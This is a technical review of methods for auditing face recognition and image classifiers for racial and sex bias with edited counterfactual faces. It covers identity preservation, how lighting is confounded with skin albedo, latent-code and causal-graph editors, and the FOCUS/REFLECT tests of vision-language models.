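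An original face and its translation look as if they belong to different groups, so neither group's own false-match rate applies to the pair. An auditor could set the threshold by comparing real strangers across the two groups, for example African faces with Caucasian ones. A translated face would then pass only if it resembled the original more than almost any real stranger from the target group did.

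A fairness test of a verification system has to edit both photographs of a person, which allows another check. The auditor can test whether two translated photographs of one person still match each other, and whether translated photographs of two different people still differ. All the translated faces belong to the target group, so the change of race no longer lowers their similarity. This check would reveal a translator that changes a person's identity differently from photograph to photograph or makes everyone look alike. It would not reveal one that gives each person a new identity that stays the same across their photographs, but that matters less for a verification test.

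Geradts also found signs that image generators make some groups look more alike than others. An automatic filter removed 70% of one generator's West African faces as near-duplicates, but only 26% of its Northern European ones. The filter used a recognition network, which could explain part of the difference, but a comparison with real photographs suggests that the generator contributed too. Synthetic faces were more alike than real faces from the same group, and this excess similarity was about twice as large for non-White faces as for White ones. The faces were generated from written descriptions rather than by translation, but a translator with the same tendency would erase more of a person's individuality when changing a White face to a non-White one than the reverse.

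### Identity in newer editors

Later work has made preserving identity a more explicit goal. *Disentangling Racial Phenotypes* (2024) describes a GAN with separate controls for race-related features such as skin, hair colour and the shapes of the nose, eyes and mouth. An auditor could use it to change only the skin, which should preserve more of the person's identity, but the audit would then test the effect of skin colour rather than of race as a whole.

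Editors based on diffusion models still face a tension between making a change and preserving the person's identity. In *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* (2026), the editor that kept identity best on celebrity portraits (0.98 on a similarity scale) followed the written instruction least well (0.55 on a separate scale). The editor that followed the instruction best scored 0.74 on that scale and 0.89 for identity. But following the instruction better doesn't always mean preserving identity less well. The paper's own method scored 0.60 for instruction-following and 0.90 for identity, both lower than the 0.71 and 0.92 of an older editor, InstructPix2Pix. Because some editors do better on both measures, a low identity score doesn't prove that the requested edit made it unavoidable.

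Few studies have measured identity after a deliberate change of race or sex. Nair and colleagues compared each edited face with other photographs of the same celebrity, which is stricter than comparing it with the source photograph. Most of their six editors kept more than 70% of the initial similarity, averaged over four successive edits. However, the study tested edits to hair, accessories and pose, and left out changes to the jaw and nose because these affect identity. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) reports strong "identity preservation" for its counterfactual faces, but it uses LPIPS, a general measure of how similar two images look. A face can score well on LPIPS because the background and hair are unchanged.

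In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used Google's Nano Banana Pro to make ten versions of each of 48 photographs of people at work, covering five racial categories and two sexes. In a check of some of the images, another model recognised the intended race and sex 97.9% of the time, about twice the success rate of the race translations by Yucer and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also checked that the changes were mostly within the face and that expressions had stayed the same, but they did not use a face recognition network to check whether identity was preserved.

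Chen and colleagues' instructions leave it unclear whether the edits were meant to preserve identity. They told the editor to produce versions of the "SAME person", but told the models under test that the images showed "two different people edited from the same original photograph". *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) is similarly ambiguous, describing six race and gender versions of a synthetic face as six distinct people with one "pseudo-identity". Chen and colleagues' questions, such as which person seems to earn more, can be answered without recognising the face. But a change of identity would still distort the answers if, for example, the versions for one race consistently looked more stern.

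Some editors also change race when the user asks for something else. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, gave three editors 84 portraits and 20 instructions that didn't mention race or skin tone, such as showing the person as a doctor or a wheelchair user. According to two vision-language models, apparent race changed in 14% of the edits of Indian faces and 1% of those of White faces, and skin became lighter in 72% to 75% of the edits of Indian and Black faces, compared with 44% for White faces. Human raters saw less lightening on average, but their ratings also differed by race. Each racial group had only 12 portraits, so a few faces may have strongly affected the exact percentages.

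Seo and colleagues added a description of the person's skin, facial structure and other features to the instruction, which reduced the problem in the editor that changed race most. On a five-point scale of race change, the score fell by 1.48 for Black faces and 1.23 for Indian faces, but by only 0.06 for White faces, which had changed little to begin with.

Such differences matter for a fairness test even if the edit has nothing to do with race. Suppose an auditor adds glasses to every face and finds that $M$'s output changes more often for Indian faces than for White ones. $M$ may be less stable on Indian faces, or the editor may have changed those faces more.

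## How lighting gets mixed up with skin colour

Translated faces can also differ from their originals in lighting. This is hard to notice, because a change of light and a change of skin colour can produce exactly the same pixels. The brightness $I$ of a pixel is roughly

$$I = a \times \ell$$

where $a$ is the *albedo*, the share of light that a surface such as skin reflects, and $\ell$ is the amount of light that falls on it. Skin with an albedo of 0.6 under a light of 0.5 has a brightness of 0.30, and so does skin with an albedo of 0.3 under a light of 1.0. The camera's exposure multiplies the brightness again, so it has the same effect as stronger or weaker light.

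A tightly cropped face doesn't show whether the skin is dark or the light is dim. If the light were twice as strong and every albedo half as large, all the pixels would stay the same. Shadows show the light's direction but not its strength, because shaded skin is darker than lit skin by the same proportion in weak and strong light. Software that estimates albedo from a crop therefore has to rely on assumptions about which skin colours are likely. In *Towards Racially Unbiased Skin Tone Estimation via Scene Disambiguation*, Feng, Bolkart and colleagues (2022) point out that the most widely used statistical model of facial appearance is based on 200 white people. Methods built on it tend to interpret a dark face as light skin in dim light.

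### Estimating skin colour from the whole scene

TRUST, proposed by Feng and colleagues, uses the rest of the photograph to estimate the light. One network estimates the overall strength and colour of the light from the whole scene. A second predicts the albedo from the cropped face and this estimate, and a third estimates the direction of the light from the crop. Training recombines albedo and light into an image and reduces its difference from the real one. If a photograph shows several people, training also penalises differences between the light estimated for each face, so a difference in brightness between two faces has to come from their albedo. The assumption that everyone is in the same light fails if one person is standing in the shade.

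To measure errors, Feng and colleagues use the *individual typology angle* (ITA), a scale of skin tone from dermatology. It starts from a colour system in which $L^*$ is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and $b^*$ runs from blue to yellow:

$$\text{ITA} = \arctan\left(\frac{L^* - 50}{b^*}\right) \times \frac{180}{\pi}$$

Lighter skin has a larger ITA. The formula describes the colour of pixels, so on an ordinary photograph the ITA also changes with the light. With $b^* = 15$, if dimmer light lowers $L^*$ from 65 to 50, the ITA falls from 45° to 0° although the skin is the same. Feng and colleagues avoid this by applying the formula to albedo. *TrustSkin* (2025), a study of software that reads facial expressions, got more stable fairness results when it grouped faces by lightness and hue instead of ITA.

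Feng and colleagues made the test set of 2,163 face crops by rendering 206 three-dimensional head scans in 50 lighting environments, so they knew the approximate albedo of every face. TRUST had an average error of 13.9°, compared with 21.4° for the best of six earlier methods. The improvement was much larger for the darkest skin, where TRUST was off by 18° and five of the earlier methods by 47° to 84°. The sixth was off by only 12° on the darkest skin, but by 95° on the lightest.

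The scene was only part of the reason, because Feng and colleagues also built a new statistical model of skin colour from 54 scans covering the full range of skin types. When they replaced it with the model of 200 white people and kept the scene information, the error on the darkest skin rose to 46°. When they kept the new model but estimated the light from the crop alone, the average error hardly changed (14.7° against 14.2° for the full method in that comparison), but the standard deviation across the six skin types rose from 2.6° to 6.6°. The scene therefore mainly helps to make the errors similar for light and dark skin. *High-Fidelity Facial Albedo Estimation via Texture Quantization* (2024) describes a later method that learned from ordinary photographs, in which skin colours were unevenly represented. That method was also worse on the lightest and darkest skin.

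### Why a translator changes the light

CycleGAN changes pixels to match the target set without estimating albedo or light, so it can change the apparent albedo, the apparent light, or both. Zhu and colleagues explain that it could turn Monet's daytime scenes into sunsets because that mapping may satisfy the adversarial and cycle-consistency losses as well as one that keeps the daylight. The second translator can easily reverse a uniform change of tint, so the reconstruction is still accurate.

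The identity-mapping loss discourages unnecessary changes in tint, but it doesn't help if A and B differ in lighting, because the translator then has to change the light to match B. Suppose the skin in A has an albedo of 0.3 under a light of 1.0, and the skin in B has an albedo of 0.6 under a light of 0.8. Skin pixels are 0.30 in A and 0.48 in B, so $G$ learns to multiply them by 1.6. An edit that changed only the skin would multiply them by 2. A grey wall with an albedo of 0.5 appears as 0.50 in A and 0.40 in B, so $G$ also learns to darken the wall. An auditor who knows only that $G$ translates between racial groups would attribute the changes in both skin and wall to race.

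Translating skin colour should not change the albedo of the background or clothes, so an auditor can compare them before and after translation to estimate how much of the change in the face comes from lighting. Face datasets often crop these out, leaving little to compare except the whites of the eyes and the teeth.

Yucer and colleagues report that their race translations were prone to fail on poorly lit originals, and they list unwanted variation in the lighting of the translated faces as a drawback. They don't measure either problem. If an auditor discards failed translations, the test may cover mostly well-lit faces, and the share of discarded faces may differ between groups.

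### How brightness affects face recognition

Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2022), in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*, measured the effect of brightness using MORPH, a collection of police photographs with consistent indoor lighting and a plain grey background. They averaged the brightness of the skin in the upper part of each face, on a scale from 0 to 255. The mean was 139 for African American men, 144 for African American women, 188 for Caucasian men and 191 for Caucasian women.

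They then used a recognition network trained with ArcFace to compare photographs of different people. They set the threshold so that about 1 in 10,000 pairs of Caucasian men falsely matched, and used the same threshold for everyone. The table gives the false-match rate in percent for pairs in which both faces were in the darkest 5%, the middle 70% or the brightest 5% of all photographs. A dash means there were fewer than a million pairs.

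| Group | Both very dark | Both in the middle | Both very bright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caucasian men | – | 0.0096 | 0.0255 |
| Caucasian women | – | 0.0359 | 0.1014 |
| African American men | 0.0462 | 0.0374 | – |
| African American women | 0.5188 | 0.3273 | – |

Very dark and very bright pairs both have more false matches than pairs of medium brightness. But brightness doesn't explain most of the difference between groups. Even at medium brightness, the false match rate for African American women is 34 times the rate for Caucasian men. A commercial system showed the same general effect of brightness but a different order of groups, with fewer false matches for African American men than for Caucasian men.

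Wu and colleagues call the darkest photographs under-exposed. Dark pixels alone can't establish this, because a correctly exposed photograph of dark skin also has them. They therefore measured how much brightness varies within a face, using the average difference between a skin pixel's brightness and the face's mean brightness. For African American women, this was 34.5 in photographs of middle brightness and 24.5 in the darkest ones. It was also lower in very bright photographs, where much of the skin is close to pure white. Less variation gives the network less information for telling people apart.

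In a verification test, if $G$ darkens the photographs of two strangers, the system may falsely match them because of the exposure. If the auditor edits only one of two photographs of the same person, the change in brightness may cause a false non-match. Wu and colleagues found that two photographs of one person had lower similarity scores when their brightness differed strongly. In either case, the decision can change without the system responding to race. The output of a classifier that relies on contrast around the eyes or mouth could change for the same reason.

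In *GANDiff-FR*, Reaj, Fahad and colleagues (2025) generated 10,000 faces from five groups and used a diffusion model to vary lighting, pose or expression one at a time. They conclude that lighting accounts for 42% of the remaining bias in face recognition, pose for 31% and expression for 27%.

These percentages are not reliable. Reaj and colleagues use them as weights in a formula that adds up the effects of lighting, pose and expression, but they don't explain how they fitted the formula, and they report no margin of error. The weights sum to exactly 100%, so the formula excludes any other cause, such as the recognition networks' training data. The result would also depend on the range chosen for each factor, because a wider range of lighting would make lighting look more important.

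The study's underlying results also conflict with each other. The accuracy figures for the five groups imply gaps of 4.4, 2.5 and 1.3 percentage points between the best and worst group for the three networks tested. The paper's table of fairness measures gives 6.3, 3.8 and 2.5 points instead. A different decision threshold could explain the mismatch, but the paper reports the larger gaps at the same strict threshold. The claim that side lighting affects darker skin more is plausible, but the 42% should not be used to correct a flip rate.

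### Changing the brightness of skin directly

Editing the skin pixels by a fixed rule avoids the unpredictable changes of a trained translator, but it still doesn't separate skin colour from lighting. In the parliament portraits that Muthukumar and colleagues edited, skin hue varied little between people, and almost all the variation was in brightness. They could therefore make skin look lighter by raising only the brightness of each skin pixel, but the same edit would also imitate a brighter lamp.

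IBM's classifier gives each face a score from 0 for female to 1 for male. After Muthukumar and colleagues lightened the dark-skinned women by adding a constant to the brightness, 86.6% of the scores changed by no more than 0.1. With the slower method, which reshapes the whole distribution of brightness, 76.6% of the scores changed that little. Darkening the light-skinned women had even less effect, and at most two of 296 became misclassified.

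The average change was not always zero. For the slower method, its 95% confidence interval for dark-skinned women was −0.071 to −0.003, so lightening made the classifier slightly more likely to call them female. The classifier could have been responding to skin colour or to apparent exposure. Results with little or no change are easier to interpret. If an edit alters apparent skin colour and lighting together but hardly changes the score, that suggests neither matters much, unless their effects cancel out.

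The work of Wu and colleagues points to another limit of adding a constant. The edit shifts every skin pixel by the same amount, so the variation within the face stays the same. If a photograph was too dark to show the features clearly, the edit brightens it without recovering the lost detail. Muthukumar and colleagues' experiment therefore tests whether the classifier reacts to the level of brightness, but not whether it would have done better with a well-lit photograph.

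### An audit that gave opposite results on generated and real faces

The result of a skin-lightness test can also depend on the starting images. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, August 2026) audited four models that score the quality or appeal of an image. Developers use such scorers to choose training images and to pick the best generated ones, so a scorer that rated one skin tone higher could change who appears in the selected images.

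Xu used 54 faces generated by the image model SDXL and 210 real photographs from FairFace. Xu edited both sets in the same way, shifting the lightness $L^*$ of the skin up or down by 5, 10 or 15 units, blending the edges and leaving the rest of the image alone. Xu then compared the scores of the lightened and darkened versions with the score of the original. In the table, a negative preference means that the scorer favoured darker skin. The shift in ITA measures how skin tone changes when a user keeps the highest-scoring of four candidates instead of a random one. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

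| Scorer | Preference, generated faces | Preference, real faces | Shift in ITA, generated faces | Shift in ITA, real faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | −0.211* | +0.032* | −26.1°* | +0.2° |
| PickScore | −0.051 | −0.008 | −5.2°* | −3.2°* |
| HPSv2 | −0.0027* | +0.0022* | −14.3°* | +4.3°* |
| ImageReward | +0.014 | +0.016 | −0.2° | −1.3° |

On the generated faces alone, LAION-Aesthetics appeared to strongly favour darker skin, but on real photographs it slightly favoured lighter skin. Not every model's preference reversed in this way. PickScore favoured darker skin in both columns for the shift in ITA, and ImageReward had no clear preference anywhere. HPSv2's preferences were tiny, but choosing the best of four images still turned them into noticeable shifts.

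On real photographs, LAION-Aesthetics and PickScore scored the original higher than both the lightened and darkened versions. Xu calls this a *fidelity preference*, a penalty for departing from the original image in either direction. To test whether this penalty depended on skin, Xu applied the same shift in lightness to everything except the skin. The penalty was then 0.81 times as large for LAION-Aesthetics (confidence interval 0.54 to 1.19) and 1.22 times as large for PickScore (0.91 to 1.62). These intervals are compatible with equal penalties, but also with fairly large differences.

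Other changes gave less uniform results. LAION-Aesthetics penalised blurring about six times as much as a change in skin lightness, whereas PickScore rewarded strong blurring. ImageReward and HPSv2 showed no consistent fidelity preference. The check outside the skin concerns only the size of the penalty and can't show whether the small remaining preference of +0.032 is a response to skin or to brightness.

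Xu attributes the large preference on generated faces mainly to the way SDXL renders different skin tones, including differences in composition and lighting. That can't be the whole explanation, because each comparison used two versions of one image, so the composition was the same. The scorer must have responded differently to the same edit on the two kinds of image. SDXL might, for example, have made the faces too bright, so that darkening the skin improved the picture. The generated images also showed only three scenes, which differed from those in the FairFace photographs. The audit therefore shows that a result on generated faces may not hold for photographs, but it doesn't identify the cause.

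Part of the difference in the last two columns may come from the ITA scale. One unit of $L^*$ changed the measured ITA by 3.35° on generated faces and by 2.05° on real ones, so the same preference for a darker version would produce a larger shift on generated faces. The difference in scale can't explain a drop from 26.1° to 0.2°, or the change of sign for HPSv2.

Xu also looked for differences between the seven racial groups in FairFace. For LAION-Aesthetics, the largest difference between two groups appeared significant, but not after Xu corrected for having picked it out of 21 comparisons. Only HPSv2 showed differences that remained significant after the correction. With 30 photographs per group, the audit could easily have missed moderate differences. It also changed only skin lightness, so it doesn't show how hair texture or face shape affect the scores.

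### Controls for lighting

An auditor can try to match the exposure of the photographs before training or testing. *Lights, Camera, Matching* (Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues, 2025) did this with real photographs of women from MORPH. Two photographs of the same Caucasian woman had a lower similarity score on average than two photographs of the same African American woman. The researchers measured this gap as $d'$, the distance between the two groups' average scores relative to the spread of the scores. They then kept 1,000 pairs from each group in which the two photographs had almost the same brightness, and $d'$ fell by 46.8%, from about 0.52 to 0.28.

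Other ways of selecting well-lit or similarly lit pairs reduced the gap by about 30% to 58%. Brightness may not explain all of this reduction, since two photographs with nearly equal brightness may also be more alike in other ways, for example because they were taken on the same day.

Matching the brightness of the skin would be a mistake when preparing sets A and B for a race translator. If the two groups differ in albedo, skin with equal pixel values was lit differently, as with the two faces of brightness 0.30 at the start of this section. Matching would pair dark skin in bright light with light skin in dim light, and $G$ would learn to change the light. Matching the brightness of a standard background, such as the grey one in MORPH, is safer, provided the same light falls on the face and the background. For the same reason, adjusting a translated face until its skin is as bright as the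 original's would undo part of the intended edit.

*Relighting*, a more ambitious method, separates albedo from light, changes the albedo and renders the face again under the original light. The result can be no better than the separation, and even TRUST has an average error of about 14°. *True to Tone?* (Schneider, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) transferred the skin tones of 827 people from photographs to a digital character, with and without TRUST, and rendered it under three kinds of lighting. Colour errors were consistently larger for darker skin. These errors come from the whole process, including the rendering, so TRUST may not cause all of them.

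Schneider and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Zeng and Kalantari, in which a face generator with adjustable lighting tended to lighten dark skin. Relighting a face to remove a difference in lighting can therefore change its skin colour. An auditor could avoid estimating albedo by rendering a digital head whose albedo is known, but would then have to show that the results also hold for photographs.

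The simplest control is a *lighting-only edit*. In the example with the grey wall, $G$ reduced the light from 1.0 to 0.8, so the auditor would multiply the whole original image by 0.8 and run $M$ on the result. Suppose $M$'s answer changes for 15 of 100 faces after translation and for 9 after the lighting-only edit. Dimmer light alone then did not change the answer for at least 6 of the 15. The other 9 remain uncertain, even if they are the same faces in both tests, because the change of race might have changed the answer without any change of light.

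A uniform change in brightness doesn't reproduce a new shadow or a warmer tint, so the auditor may need several lighting edits. If $M$ receives only a tight crop of the face, dimming the light and darkening the skin change the image in nearly the same way, so a lighting-only edit would reproduce much of the skin-tone effect the auditor wanted to measure. The lighting-only edit is a more informative control when the image includes a background or clothes, because dimmer light darkens those too and a change of skin colour does not.

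## How generators that take the attribute as an input differ

CycleGAN's translator $G$ takes one input, a photograph. Its training determines what it changes and by how much, so an auditor can't halve the change or specify that the smile should stay the same. Other generators take the attribute as a second input, which may be a direction, a number, a set of labels or a written instruction. With some of them, an auditor can edit one face by graded amounts or hold other named traits fixed.

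### Moving along a direction in a generator's code

A GAN makes an image from a list of random numbers called a *latent code*. Denton and colleagues trained a GAN on CelebA to turn codes of 128 numbers into small face images. Similar codes give similar faces, so adding a short vector to a code changes the face slightly. A well-chosen vector changes mainly one trait.

To find such vectors, they needed codes for photographs with known traits, but a GAN only turns codes into images. They generated faces from known codes and trained a second network, an encoder, to recover each code from its face. For heavy make-up, for example, they used the encoder to estimate codes for 800 photographs that CelebA labels as having the trait and 800 that it labels as lacking it. They then fitted a flat boundary between the two groups of codes. The direction for make-up, $v$, is the vector of length 1 at right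 angles to that boundary.

The generator turns a code $z$ into a face $g(z)$, and the edited face is $g(z + tv)$, where the step $t$ runs from −1 (less make-up) to 1 (more make-up). The *score sensitivity* is the signed change in the smile classifier's score from the original face to the edited one, averaged over random codes. The *classification sensitivity* is the share of faces that gain the label "smiling" minus the share that lose it.

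The edit moves the code in a single direction, but this can change several traits at once. Suppose the first number of a code controls lipstick and the second controls beards, and few of the faces with make-up have beards. The best boundary between faces with and without make-up then depends on both numbers, and the direction might be (0.8, −0.6). One step in that direction raises the lipstick number by 0.8 and lowers the beard number by 0.6. Denton and colleagues reduced this problem by balancing the two groups for smiling and for CelebA's "Male" label, but moving along the make-up direction still sometimes added or removed a beard or changed the length of the hair.

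On real photographs, the smile classifier was right 89.3% of the time. Among people who weren't smiling, it wrongly detected a smile in 19.0% of those with heavy make-up and 12.3% of those without. These error rates can't show whether make-up caused the difference. The edits suggest that the classifier responds to more than the mouth. When Denton and colleagues changed apparent age, make-up, hair colour or stubble, its answer flipped on some faces, although the mouths looked nearly the same. The average score changed roughly in proportion to the size of the edit. They report the sizes of these effects only as plotted curves, and they judged the mouths by eye, without a panel of raters.

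The classifier's label could also flip because its answers are erratic. One test of this used pairs of generated faces that the classifier had labelled as smiling. New faces were generated from codes between the two in each pair, and the classifier labelled 98% of them as smiling too, so its answers don't often change between similar faces.

Denton and colleagues chose not to edit the "Male" label because they expected the edit to change only a set of features that people commonly read as signs of gender. They recommend editing observable features instead, so their audit covers beards and make-up rather than sex.

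### Removing the attribute from the code

Joo and Kärkkäinen did edit apparent sex and race, and they started from real photographs. They adapted FaderNetwork, which consists of an encoder $e$ and a decoder $d$. The encoder turns a photograph $x$ into a code, and the decoder turns the code and a number $s$ for the sensitive attribute back into an image. During training, $s$ is the person's labelled sex, and the decoder has to reproduce the photograph:

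$$d(e(x), s) \approx x$$

If the code still contained the person's sex, the decoder could use that and ignore $s$, so changing $s$ would have no effect. A discriminator is therefore trained to predict $s$ from the code, and the encoder is penalised when the prediction is correct. Once the discriminator does no better than chance, the decoder has to rely on $s$ for apparent sex, so an auditor can change apparent sex by changing $s$.

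Removing sex from the code can also remove information about other traits. If 40% of the men and 60% of the women in the training photographs smile, the discriminator can use a code that records every smile to help predict sex. Training therefore makes the encoder record smiles less accurately, and the decoder has to infer them partly from $s$. Changing $s$ to make a face more feminine would then add smiles, as CycleGAN does when smiling is more common in one of its two training sets. Joo and Kärkkäinen avoided this by training the decoder with extra inputs for correlated traits, such as smiling and youth, and holding those inputs constant while changing $s$.

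Their second safeguard was the mask, which limited changes to the facial skin as marked by a separate network. Unlike the extra inputs, the mask doesn't depend on what the generator has learned. But it creates mismatches, such as a very feminine face with a man's haircut and suit. The resulting slopes measure the effect of the face alone, which may be smaller than the combined effect of all the usual signs of sex.

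CelebA contains mostly white people, so for the race edits they added photographs of celebrities from online lists sorted by ethnicity. They collected 64,500 source images of people at work and made more than 300,000 edited ones. They used seven steps for sex but only five for race, to save money on the four commercial services. The steps run from −2 to 2, but the training labels covered only −1 to 1, so the faces at the ends of the range are more exaggerated than any the network learned from.

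If a label comes up on $n_k$ images at step $s_k$ and on $n_0$ at the neutral step, and $r_k = n_k / n_0$, its slope is

$$b = \frac{\sum_k s_k r_k}{\sum_k s_k^2}$$

The formula is short because the steps are symmetric around zero. If a label appears on 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 faces at steps −2 to 2, the ratios are 0.6, 0.8, 1, 1.2 and 1.4, and the slope is 2/10 = 0.2. A label that rises from 6 to 14 faces has the same slope as one that rises from 6,000 to 14,000, so a large slope doesn't necessarily mean that many people are affected.

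Joo and Kärkkäinen conclude that the services responded less to race than to sex. Their tables list 68 labels with a clear slope for sex and 36 for race, none of them from Amazon's service. However, the sex scale had seven steps and the race scale five, which makes a trend for sex easier to detect, and the units of the two scales aren't comparable. The largest slope in the study was for race, at −0.69 for IBM's label "woman orator". Negative values mean that the label is more common on faces edited to look Black. A straight line with this slope through the neutral face would give a negative count for the whitest faces, so the real relation must be curved.

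The labels that differ by race don't follow one stereotype. IBM's service gave "scientist" more often to the Black versions (−0.183). It also gave them "President of the U.S." (−0.367) and "first lady" (−0.323) more often, perhaps because of photographs of the Obamas. Clarifai's service gave "beautiful" (0.074) and "physician" (0.053) more often to the white versions.

### Joining the generator to a causal graph

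Dash and colleagues object to holding fixed the traits that the sensitive attribute influences, so they built ImageCFGen to change those traits too. The auditor supplies a photograph, its labels and a graph showing which traits influence which. In the graph for their age experiment, arrows run from youth to grey hair, glasses and a receding hairline, and from all of these to the image.

Given a photograph of a young person with none of those three traits, ImageCFGen makes an older version using the three-step calculation behind counterfactual fairness.

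1. *Abduction* infers the background factors that explain the person's traits, and an encoder turns the image and its labels into a code.
2. *Intervention* sets "young" to "no" and removes any arrows that lead into it, so that no other trait can change it back.
3. *Prediction* recalculates the traits that youth influences. The generator then makes an image from the old code and the new labels.

The encoder $e$ maps an image $x$ and its original labels $c$ to a code, and the generator $g$ combines that code with the updated labels $c'$ to produce the counterfactual $x' = g(e(x, c), c')$. The code carries over whatever the labels don't describe, such as pose and background.

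The background factors determine whether this person turns grey. Suppose 2% of young people and 40% of older people have grey hair, and everyone has a hidden number $u$ between 0 and 1. Under one possible rule, young people are grey if $u$ is below 0.02 and older people are grey if it is below 0.40. A young person without grey hair must have a $u$ of at least 0.02, so their chance of turning grey when made older is 0.38/0.98, or about 39%.

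Another rule fits the same percentages. Young people are again grey if $u$ is below 0.02, but older people are grey if $u$ is above 0.60. When made older, a grey-haired young person stays grey under the first rule but loses the grey hair under the second. We can't determine which rule is correct from data on how common grey hair is at each age, however much we collect. Dash and colleagues acknowledge that a correct counterfactual needs the true equations as well as the true graph. They assume a simple family of equations and estimate the rest from data.

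They tested a classifier that predicts CelebA's label "Attractive". The generator doesn't reproduce photographs exactly, so they compared each edited face with a reconstruction of the original from the same code. They measured bias as the share of faces whose prediction changed from "not attractive" to "attractive" minus the share whose prediction changed the other way. They treated values above 0.05 as significant.

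| Change to the image | Flip rate | Flips towards "attractive" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |
| Fringe | 10.6% | 52.6% | 0.005 |
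| Mirror image | 7.3% | 43.6% | −0.009 |
| Brighter image | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |

Adding pale skin moved the answers towards "attractive" for all three hair colours. (The paper's text gives the opposite direction for blond hair, but the numbers in its table agree with each other.) Brightening the whole image flipped slightly more answers than any of the edits did, but equally in both directions, so the preference for pale skin is probably not just a response to a brighter picture.

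In these tests, the graph has no arrows between the traits, so the prediction step changes nothing beyond the requested labels. The causal model matters only in the experiment on age, where making young faces older gave a bias of −0.136 and making older faces younger gave 0.087. These figures include the effects of grey hair, glasses and hairline, as the graph requires.

Dash and colleagues also offer a proof that a classifier with zero bias satisfies counterfactual fairness. They measure bias as an average over many faces, but counterfactual fairness applies to each person. The brightness test has almost no bias but still changes the answer for 19.2% of the faces.

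To reduce the classifier's bias, the researchers trained it further with a penalty on the difference between its outputs for the reconstructed face and the edited face. The bias for black hair with pale skin fell from 0.159 to 0.032, while accuracy fell only from 82.6% to 82.3%. For blond hair with pale skin, the bias went from 0.077 to −0.041, a slight preference in the other direction.

In one test of the images, 66 people looked at ten pairs, each a reconstruction and an edited face, and tried to pick the edited one. They got 5.15 right on average, about what guessing would give. The edited faces therefore look no more artificial than the reconstructions, but the reconstructions are visibly imperfect, and the test doesn't show that only the requested trait changed. A second test used handwritten digits in which thicker strokes are brighter by a known rule, so the edits could be compared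 with the correct result. ImageCFGen had a higher median error than DeepSCM, an earlier causal method, for changes in thickness (0.41 against 0.25) and a lower one for changes in brightness (10.7 against 12.5).

#### If the graph is wrong

Dash and colleagues did not test a wrong graph, but we can work out its effect from the three steps. If the arrow from youth to grey hair is missing, the older face keeps its brown hair, and the test covers only wrinkles and other facial signs of age. The same happens if the arrow points from grey hair to youth, because intervening on youth removes any arrow pointing into it.

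An arrow that shouldn't be in the causal graph does more harm. Dash and colleagues criticise an earlier graph for faces that has an arrow from gender to smiling. If an auditor used that graph to test a smile detector, the prediction step would change some of the smiles along with apparent sex, so even a perfect detector would look biased.

A face made with the wrong causal graph can look just as real as one made with the right graph, so the error can't be detected by looking at the images. An auditor could repeat the test with several plausible graphs and trust only the results that hold for all of them. Dash and colleagues list the need for an accurate graph as a limitation and call their method unsuitable for deployment.

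### Editors that follow written instructions

Newer editors need no labels or special training by the auditor. Chen and colleagues used one of them, Nano Banana Pro, to make FOCUS, a dataset of 480 images. They started with 48 photographs of chief executives, doctors, lawyers, teachers, nurses and cooks, eight of each, and made ten images from each photograph. They used the same instruction every time, changing only the name of the target group. The instruction was to keep the background, clothes, pose, expression, approximate age and lighting the same, but it allowed changes to hair and accessories if the face would otherwise look wrong.

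The editor redraws the whole picture, so only the wording keeps these other traits from changing. Chen and colleagues measured an average pixel difference of 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it. An automatic check found that 12.1% of the images had a different expression from the usual one for their photograph. Removing these images left the ranking of groups almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.94) on whom one would rather approach, the question most likely to depend on expression.

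Because the body and clothes stay the same, half the images combine a face of one sex with the body of the other. When the models estimated salaries, the gap between male and female faces was 0.148 on these images and 0.112 on those where face and body matched. The mismatch may therefore make the gap look larger, but it doesn't explain all of it.

REFLECT, the accompanying set of tests, has three tasks. The first shows a model two versions of one photograph and asks which person seems to earn more, which seems better educated, or which one the model would feel more comfortable asking for directions. Each photograph gives 45 pairs, for a total of 2,160 per question. Chen and colleagues asked about every pair in both orders and discarded 19.2% of the comparisons, mostly because the model refused to answer.

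They report results for four models. For each pair of groups, they calculated how often one group won. The table gives the average distance from an even split in percentage points, so 0 means no preference and 50 means one group in each pair always wins.

| Model | Income | Education | Asking for directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4 | 42.3 | 17.6 |
| GPT-5 | 41.8 | 39.3 | 22.1 |
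| Llama 3.2 | 39.1 | 18.0 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 38.0 | 24.6 | 29.0 |

The models usually chose men as the higher earners and women as the safer people to approach. On income, they often favored white men and often ranked Black women below everyone else. These preferences are very consistent but not necessarily strong, because when two images differ only in the face and the model has to choose, even a slight preference can decide every comparison.

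The models were also instructed to estimate how people in society might judge others, even if those judgements reflect stereotypes. A model that has learned the stereotypes but would never apply them could give the same answers as one that does. The task is therefore better evidence of what the models associate with a face than of how they would treat an applicant.

In the second task, a model sees one image and picks a salary bracket or a level of education. All the models with usable results put men in higher salary brackets than women on average, and most non-white groups in lower ones than white people. For education, GPT-5 and Llama assigned higher levels to women, while Qwen assigned higher levels to men. The fifth model, DeepSeek-VL2, gave nearly the same answer every time.

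With 48 photographs, many of these gaps could be due to chance. When Chen and colleagues resampled the photographs, the average gap between the sexes was clearly different from zero in only one of eight combinations of model and question, and the racial gap was in four. They relied more on a measure of the distance between the groups' answers, which was above zero in all eight. That is weak evidence, because the distance can't be negative, so random variation alone pushes it above zero.

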